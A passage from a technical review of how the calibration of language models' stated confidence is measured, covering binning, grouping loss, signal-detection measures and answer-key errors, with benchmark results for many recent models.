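Underconfidence on easy questions can hide overconfidence on hard ones. If a model's confidence is 80% on every question, and it gets 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though its confidence is off by 15 points on each half.

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, an open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

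Researchers call this hidden error "grouping loss", the average squared difference between each subgroup's accuracy and the accuracy of all answers with the same confidence. In the example, it is 0.15², or 0.0225, out of a Brier score of 0.16. For the birth dates, Chen and colleagues estimated that it was at least 0.002 out of 0.114. Their estimate looks negligible beside the failures they plotted by nationality because it is a lower bound and averages over everyone. Correcting a model's overall calibration does not necessarily reduce grouping loss. According to *Beyond calibration* (2022), the image-recognition model ConvNeXt had more grouping loss than ordinary calibration error.

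The obvious remedy is to draw a separate curve for each group. A stricter version, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example. If medicine is on the list, users can trust the confidence on medical questions on average. But the guarantee covers only the listed groups, and nobody can list every group that matters. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) is an attempt to overcome this limit. Chen and colleagues used a decision tree, which splits data by the features that best separate it, to find groups they had not thought of. They built the tree on one part of the data and measured the groups on another, because a search through enough groups will turn up some that look badly calibrated by chance.

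### The choice of bins

With ten bins, the ECE can depend on which bin includes an answer at exactly 80%. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 50 at 85% and gets 35 right. Guo and colleagues count 80% in the bin from 70% to 80%, so the two sets fall in different bins. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 15 points, and the ECE is 0.125. Michael and colleagues draw their curves with bins that include the lower end, so both sets would fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence there is 82.5% and accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.025. Language models tend to state multiples of five, so many of their answers lie exactly on a border between bins.

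The number of bins matters too. If we split a bin in two, the ECE of the same answers stays the same or goes up, because errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel inside it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this with GPT-5.2's answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
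| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

A difference of 0.03 in ECE between two models could therefore come entirely from their evaluators' choice of bins. A large ECE can be less sensitive to that choice. *Beyond the Final Layer* tested Llama 3 on questions in languages other than English and got an ECE between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which doesn't depend on the bins.

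For stated confidence, we can avoid the choice by giving each stated value its own group, as in the example of 100 answers. Dai and Wang found that models used only 15 to 28 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. But models rarely use some of those values, so their groups are small.

Smoothing is a more general remedy. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, object that binned ECE can jump when a confidence changes very slightly, as it would if the 50 answers at 80% moved to 80.1% under Guo and colleagues' rule. Their method has no bin borders. At each level of confidence, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all the answers, with weights that fall along a bell curve as answers get further away. It then averages the absolute values of those results. The width of the bell curve replaces the bin width, and *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*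 objects that somebody has to choose it. Błasiok and Nakkiran use a fixed rule. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width must equal the calibration error it produces, and a program finds that width by trial. The fixed rule makes results comparable between papers, but smoothing still blends neighbouring answers, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

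### Noise in small bins

If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. With 100 answers the average gap is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is about 1. The ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. A calibrated model with 100 answers spread over ten bins can easily have an ECE near 0.1, which is higher than that of the overconfident model in the first example.

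*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured this bias on simulated data, where the true error is known. The bias depended on the number of answers and the number of bins, and it was consistently smaller for bins with equal numbers of answers than for bins of equal width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers and sets the number of bins from the size of the test. A test of 1,000 questions gets 11 bins of about 91 answers each. But 42% of GPT-5.2's answers had a confidence of 95%, and bins of this kind have to split such a group arbitrarily.

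Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an extreme example of small bins, in which each distinct forecast has its own bin. The events have true chances anywhere between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows and states the exact chance of each event, while another always says 50%. The first forecaster almost never gives the same figure twice, so each bin's accuracy is 0 or 1 and the ECE is at least one third. The second forecaster's ECE approaches zero as events accumulate. Larger bins reduce the effect, but Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all forecasts with their average never worsens the score on any calibration measure known before theirs, including smoothed ones.

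Their own measure splits the range of predicted probabilities in two at a random point, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible splits. No forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, but giving the same well-chosen probability every time can score almost as well, because the measure rewards only calibration.

Confidence intervals show how much of the gap between confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. In the first example, 45 of the 60 answers given at 90% confidence were right, and a 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 63% to 84%. Since 90% lies outside it, chance is unlikely to explain the overconfidence. The 40 answers given at 60% confidence were right exactly 60% of the time, but the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the true calibration error there could be well over 10 points.

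Researchers commonly use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in ECE and AUROC. Dai and Wang made 10,000 new sets of answers, each the size of the original, by drawing at random from their results with repeats allowed. They recomputed the scores for each set and took the range that held the middle 95%. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias in the ECE, because every resampled set has its own chance gaps between confidence and accuracy. Error bars also need a label that explains what variation they show. ffrench-Constant and colleagues' error bars show the spread over three runs of the same 200 questions, so they are little help in estimating how the scores would change with 200 new ones.

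### Confidence crowded at the ceiling

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the ECE can be deceptively low whenever accuracy is high. In Xiong and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4 gave 100% confidence for every answer on school mathematics, yet its ECE was only 0.064. Guo and colleagues tested a network that read house numbers and had an ECE of only 0.4%, but it also got fewer than 2% of the numbers wrong. They note that, relative to its error rate, it was about as well calibrated as their other networks.

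Crowding is worse when accuracy is low. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% of them right. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance. A calibration curve for such a model may show points all along the confidence axis, but all except the last represent only a few answers. The standard curve doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so Guo and colleagues added a histogram of confidence beside it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* shows the distribution in the same plot.

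A top bin from 90% to 100% also mixes nearly certain answers with certain ones. If a model is right 98% of the time when it says 91%, and 86% of the time when it says 100%, a bin with equal numbers of the two shows a gap of only 3.5 points between average confidence and accuracy. Michael and colleagues therefore put answers at exactly 100% in their own bin. Dai and Wang instead asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. This lowered GPT-5.2's average ECE from 0.08 to 0.05, but a coarser scale can't add information that the model lacks.

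### Measures from signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people judge their own answers, apart from how well they do the task. Dai and Wang apply it to language models. A hit is a right answer given with high confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. If 90% counts as high confidence in the first example, the hit rate is 65% (45 of 69 right answers) and the false-alarm rate is 48% (15 of 31 wrong answers).

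The next step is to convert each rate to a *z*-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Here the *z*-scores are 0.39 and −0.04, and their difference, 0.43, measures how far confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Equal rates would give zero. The full measure, meta-d′, is the task skill an ideal judge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. Dividing it by d′, the actual skill, gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. The M-ratio is meant to allow comparisons between easy and hard tests.

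These measures don't detect miscalibration either, and they rely on bell-curve assumptions that are harder to justify when confidence levels are bunched together. If all right answers have high confidence, the hit rate is 100% and its *z*-score is infinite, so Dai and Wang add 0.5 to each count. The result also depends on the cut-off for high confidence. Psychologists calculate d′ from the answers to the task, but Dai and Wang calculate it from stated confidence, so their M-ratios aren't directly comparable with published ones for people.

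### The questions and the answer key

A model that is perfectly calibrated on one set of questions can be miscalibrated on another. The earlier model that says 80% on everything gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right. If users ask three hard questions for every easy one, its accuracy is 72.5% and it is overconfident by 7.5 points. Language models show a version of this called the hard-easy effect, in which their confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. For image models, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that those with the best calibration on familiar kinds of images were also the best calibrated on several unfamiliar kinds. A ranking of models by calibration may thus carry over to new questions better than the size of their calibration errors. The safest remedy is to test on questions like those users will ask, or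 at least to draw a curve for each level of difficulty.

Evaluators also change which questions they score when they drop answers. Suppose two models are each given 100 four-option questions, 20 of them very hard. Each model answers the other 80 with 90% confidence and gets 72 right. On the hard ones, the first model refuses, while the second answers with 60% confidence and gets 5 right. If refusals are excluded, the first model has an ECE of zero and the second has 0.07, even though the first might have done no better on the hard questions if it had answered them.

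For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. This raises the Brier score of a model that refuses often. These random answers can't reveal miscalibration, because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. They can also misrepresent the model's confidence. Most refusals were on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and most of those were over copyright rather than doubt.

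Other researchers remove such replies, sometimes in large numbers. In one of Cacioli's test conditions, the program could read only 66 of 498 answers, so he treats the comparison as not fully controlled. Michael and colleagues started with 230 logic questions from a law school admission test and had 86 left after cleaning, an average of about eight in each of 11 bins. They compared models on the 751 of 808 life-expectancy questions that every model answered. This treats the models equally but can leave out the hardest questions.

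Mistakes in the answer key make a model look overconfident, especially at high confidence. Suppose the key to a set of yes/no questions is wrong 5% of the time. If a model is 99% confident and right 99% of the time, its answers will match the key only 94.1% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05), so it appears overconfident by about 5 points. At 60% confidence, the gap is only 1 point. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Errors by a program that marks free-text answers cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues checked 50 of their program's decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Some questions also have several defensible answers, so checking cannot produce a single correct key for them.

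### What a calibration report should show

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration results, although GPT-4's had. They propose that every benchmark publish a calibration score beside its main score and that leaderboards include a column for calibration. If that column showed only the ECE, a model could rank first on it by giving the same confidence to every answer.

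A trustworthy report first explains how the evaluators obtained the model's confidence, including the exact prompt. It shows an interval and the number of answers for each point on the curve. Alongside the ECE, it gives the binning rule, average confidence and accuracy, the Brier score with its three parts, and AUROC. It also gives the scores for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, so readers can see what the model's own confidence values add. It includes separate curves for the topics and difficulty levels that matter to users. It also gives the number of refusals and unreadable replies, how they were scored, and how the answer key was checked.

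The most useful addition would be a file listing the confidence, mark and topic of every answer. Readers could use it to redraw the curve with other bins or split it by topic. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures need only the confidence and the mark, and that most benchmarks already make both available. Evaluators who keep their questions private to stop models from training on them, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, could publish the file without revealing the questions.

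## How closely does stated confidence follow accuracy in recent models?

Stated confidence in recent models rises and falls with accuracy, but usually by too little. Most models are therefore overconfident on hard questions, and many are underconfident on easy ones. The broadest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analyses before running the tests, which limits the freedom to pick favourable results. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters).

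### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Most prompts told the model to reason briefly, answer, and give the probability that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions the model gave a probability for every option. Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Averaging their results for each model and question set, weighted by the number of questions, gives about 81% and 72%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points in both cases.

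That gap is an average of very different results. Taking the mean of the eleven models on each set gives:

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic puzzles (LSAT) | 84% | 59% | 25 |
| Judging a supplied answer (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | 7 |
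| School science (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 82% | 94% | −12 |

On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

The models fell into two groups on the logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got at least 95% of them right with an average confidence of 94%, so they were slightly underconfident. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right with an average confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by about 41 points. That gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 86 puzzles.

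HaluEval instead measures a model's confidence in answers supplied to it. The model receives a passage, a question and an answer that is false about half the time, and the prompt presents the answer as the model's own. The "accuracy" of 52% is the share of true answers in the set, so it is the same for every model. A perfect judge would give nearly 100% to the true answers and nearly 0% to the false ones, averaging about 52%. The average was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which means Claude Sonnet 4 gave high confidence to most of the false answers too.

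### LifeEval, a test with a known chance of success

Difficulty is hard to study with ordinary questions because harder questions usually differ from easier ones in other ways too. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. In one example, the prompt describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model must estimate his age at death and give its confidence that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. It might reply with 78 years and a confidence of 0.35.

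To score this reply, the researchers work out how many such men die between 73 and 83. US life tables give *q*ᵢ, the chance that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For a person who has reached age *a*, the chance of reaching a later age *i* is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between:

*S*ᵢ = (1 − *q*ₐ) × (1 − *q*ₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − *q*ᵢ₋₁)

The chance of dying at exactly age *i* is *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ. Adding this up over every age in the window gives the true chance that the estimate is close enough.

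Suppose a woman has reached 100, a model guesses that she will die at 101, and the window is one year either way. Suppose her chance of dying at each age, if she reaches it, is 0.35 at 100, 0.38 at 101 and 0.40 at 102. She then dies at 100 with probability 0.35, at 101 with probability 0.65 × 0.38 = 0.247, and at 102 with probability 0.65 × 0.62 × 0.40 = 0.161. Her true chance of dying within the window is about 76%, so a stated confidence of 50% is 26 points too low.

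Each guess is scored by its true chance of being right, instead of being marked right or wrong as originally planned. This removes the luck of individual outcomes, so even a single reply has an accuracy between 0% and 100%. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and its chance of success measures how easy the question is. Over the whole test, the best guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time. Ten of the eleven models came within 4 points of that, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.4%. Nearly all the differences in calibration therefore come from the stated confidence rather than the ages guessed.

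When the window was one year either way, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. At twenty years, the models had become underconfident, with confidence at 80.5% and the true chance at 92.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope | Multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 18.0% |
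| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 98.8% |
| **Chat** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 100% |
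| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 100% |

The slope in the table is how many points overconfidence rises when a question gets one point harder. Accuracy falls almost point for point with difficulty, because most guesses are close to the best possible ones. A model whose confidence doesn't fall at all therefore has a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3's confidence, for example, stayed near 80% whatever the question. A slope of zero would mean that confidence fell as fast as accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to that. The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

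The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Michael and colleagues attribute this rounding to the human text that models imitate. It is specific to the numbers models write, since fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they obtained from GPT-4o and the Llama models were multiples of 5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't produce errors as large as those in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always rounded and still had a small calibration error.

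Two things complicate the contrast between reasoning and chat models. First, Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model here, but it solved the logic puzzles as well as the best reasoning models and has a similar hard-easy slope. Second, models may have memorised the life tables, which are public and have probably appeared in training text. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search all the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% from o3, but in almost none from GPT-4o or the three Claude models. Removing every suspect reply leaves only 35 to 45 questions for each of the first three models, but about 700 replies each for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. On those replies the slopes are 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.60 for GPT-4o, so the reasoning model's advantage in this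 comparison doesn't depend on a memorised table.

### Why hard questions bring overconfidence

Psychologists described the hard-easy effect in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. In this explanation, difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it.

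Noise can produce the effect even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model correctly identifies which kind it has been given three times out of four. A quarter of the questions it judges easy are actually hard, so it gets 80% of that group right. It gets 60% of the questions it judges hard right. If it states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, its calibration curve lies exactly on the diagonal.

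A hard-easy effect is not in itself evidence of miscalibration, as sorting the same answers by real difficulty shows. The model's confidence is 80% on three quarters of the easy questions and 60% on the rest, an average of 75%, while its accuracy is 90%. On the hard questions, its confidence averages 65% and its accuracy is 50%. It therefore appears underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones, although no forecaster with the same information could do better.

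LifeEval is a stricter test because the prompt states the width of the window, so a model doesn't have to detect that a one-year window is harder than a twenty-year one. Between those two windows, the true chance of being right rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. On a straight line between the two results, confidence would match accuracy at about 66%, with overconfidence below that level and underconfidence above it. Random error in the stated figure may still contribute to this pattern, since a 10% chance leaves far more room to err upwards than downwards. But a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed, was not using the window width it had been given.

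Noise also can't explain overconfidence on average, since average confidence and average accuracy are both 70% in the example with easy and hard questions. Michael and colleagues attribute part of their 9-point gap to the choice of questions, because a test with enough hard ones will make an insensitive model look overconfident overall. They attribute another part to models lacking relevant facts and having no sign that those facts are missing.

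### Fifteen newer models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested later models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups. Some require picturing physical objects, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Others are calculations in which a small slip leads to a wrong option, or requests for a particular word in a well-known book. The last group contains facts that a model should have no means of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

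The ranking uses the Brier score (lower is better). Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random baseline of 0.1875, but a less accurate model can do so even if its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy. The fourth column below therefore gives the score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), that each model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
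|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
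| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

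Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score. Gemini got more questions right, but Opus gained more from its confidence figures, which improved on giving the same figure every time by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random baseline, but its confidence was still informative. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would clearly have done better with a constant figure. Flash-Lite's confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the physical and book questions. It was also one of the newest models tested, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

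The volunteer gained more from confidence than any model did, but one person is too small a sample to compare people with models. The two top models lead the volunteer by 0.002, which is well within the variation between runs.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that both reasoning effort and model size improve calibration. The evidence from GPT-5 is mixed. With little reasoning it scored 0.141, worse than with standard or high effort, but it also did worse than the smaller Mini and Nano models, which goes against the claim about size. High effort was no better than standard.

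Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. Some options were probably more plausible than others, so educated guesses helped.

### Forecasting which conjectures a model can prove

The tests so far concern answers that a model has already given. A mathematician choosing a problem for a model needs a forecast of whether the model will solve it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested such forecasts with one model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. In August 2026, the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. For each conjecture, it estimated that it had at least a 50% chance of settling it in one or two focused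 sessions. It then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies that checked one another.

Khaitan and colleagues removed eight problems that turned out to have been solved before the forecasts, three that were not clear true-or-false questions, and two that the model had answered only because the wording left out a condition. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, each with a proof or counterexample that the proof checker Lean accepted. Its forecasts had implied that it would solve about 54.

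| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 50% on every problem. The model kept only problems with high forecasts, but the gap still shows miscalibration because calibration has to hold at high confidence too. Because of this selection, it is unknown how often the model would have solved problems it rated below 50%.

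The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating the success rate. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, where chance would give 0.5. Dividing every forecast by six would have brought the average forecast close to the success rate without changing the ranking. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is only about two standard errors above chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the successes were not all independent, as one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

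Khaitan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the model's tendency to treat a plausible reduction as nearly a proof. On the problem that had the 90% forecast, the model reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it then couldn't prove.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test tended to overestimate themselves the most. They proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim to find a similar pattern in language models. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four sets: school and university subjects (MMLU), science (ARC), trivia (TriviaQA) and choosing the right continuation of an everyday situation (HellaSwag).

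| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 0.10 |

The claim depends almost entirely on Kimi K2, whose results are hard to believe. It got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model would have to recognise the right answers and avoid them to score that low. On MMLU it got 39%, although it scores close to 90% in other evaluations. Most likely, a program misread or mismarked its answers. The confidence data also look faulty. Claude Haiku 4.5's reported confidence has an average of 86 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 41, but with that average the standard deviation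 can't be above about 35. Ghosh and Panday interpret the wide spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question.

Without Kimi K2, overconfidence no longer falls consistently as accuracy rises, because the most accurate model is more overconfident than the second most accurate. The remaining tendency for less accurate models to be more overconfident can be explained without assuming that they lack self-knowledge, since confidence is nearly the same at every level of accuracy. Across the twelve combinations of the other three models and the four question sets, accuracy runs from 46% to 93%, while confidence rises by only about 0.01 points for each point of accuracy. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it falls by about 0.99 points for each point of accuracy.

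This is regression to the mean in a broad sense. When two measures are only loosely related, an extreme value of one tends to go with a more ordinary value of the other. The test's 6,000 questions rule out the narrower sense, in which weak models just had bad luck, because the standard error of a model's accuracy is less than one percentage point.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation also implies that weaker models should be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlations in the last column of the table don't support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, had the lowest correlation, although its confidence varied so little that the figure is not very informative. The LifeEval results are better evidence. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed ages almost equally well, but one was overconfident by 27 points and the other not at all, so something other than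 skill at the task must explain the difference.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2) on program-generated yes/no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, by amounts ranging from about 20 percentage points for o1 to about 60 for GPT-3.5. People recruited online answered 66% of a sample of the questions correctly and estimated that they had answered 70% correctly.

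When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1 and by about 5 points for people. Sun and colleagues interpret the models' steep decline as a Dunning-Kruger effect, because the models become more overconfident as they become less sure. Regression to the mean does not explain this, because random error in confidence would make the slope gentler, like the one seen in people. Some low confidence figures would be low by accident, so accuracy at that level would not be as low.

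A steep slope instead suggests that the models express a wide range of accuracy using only the top of the scale. A model that is right 85% of the time when its stated confidence is 100% would be right only about 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. It is badly calibrated, but small differences in its confidence correspond to large differences in accuracy, so it has more insight into its mistakes than the name implies.

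Sun and colleagues also measured how models' answers affect users' accuracy and confidence. Participants answered a question, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw its confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further.

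### Figures for the latest models

The main public source for newer models is the system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. System cards contain many accuracy figures but few direct measures of calibration. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* notes that leading models showed low accuracy and low calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, but that description was written when the exam was new. In mid-2025, leading models that answered without extended reasoning got only about 4% to 7% of the exam's text questions right.

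In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on this exam without tools, compared with 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for Claude Opus 5. The summary table gives no calibration error for these scores. However, accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 5% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 95 points, while one that is right 60.9% of the time can be overconfident by at most 39.1, even if it is certain of every answer. Part of any fall in calibration error on this exam will therefore come from higher accuracy rather than better judgment of which answers are right.

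Developers more often report abstention, meaning how often a model declines to answer when unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests that grade answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain and subtract the number incorrect from the number correct. Answering therefore raises the score on average only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. A good score shows that a model declines roughly when its chance of being right is below 50%, but not whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

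By these measures, some recent models answer too readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often stated answers confidently when it was unsure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 50% for the same model, and attributes this to the model answering more often when uncertain. The rate means that, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer half the time instead of declining.

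Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, answering more questions raises the net score only when more than half of the extra answers are right. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, which also penalises wrong answers, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer only 2% of the time and did no better than Mythos 5, so its extra answers were probably right no more than about half the time.

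## Why are base models often calibrated and chat models often not?

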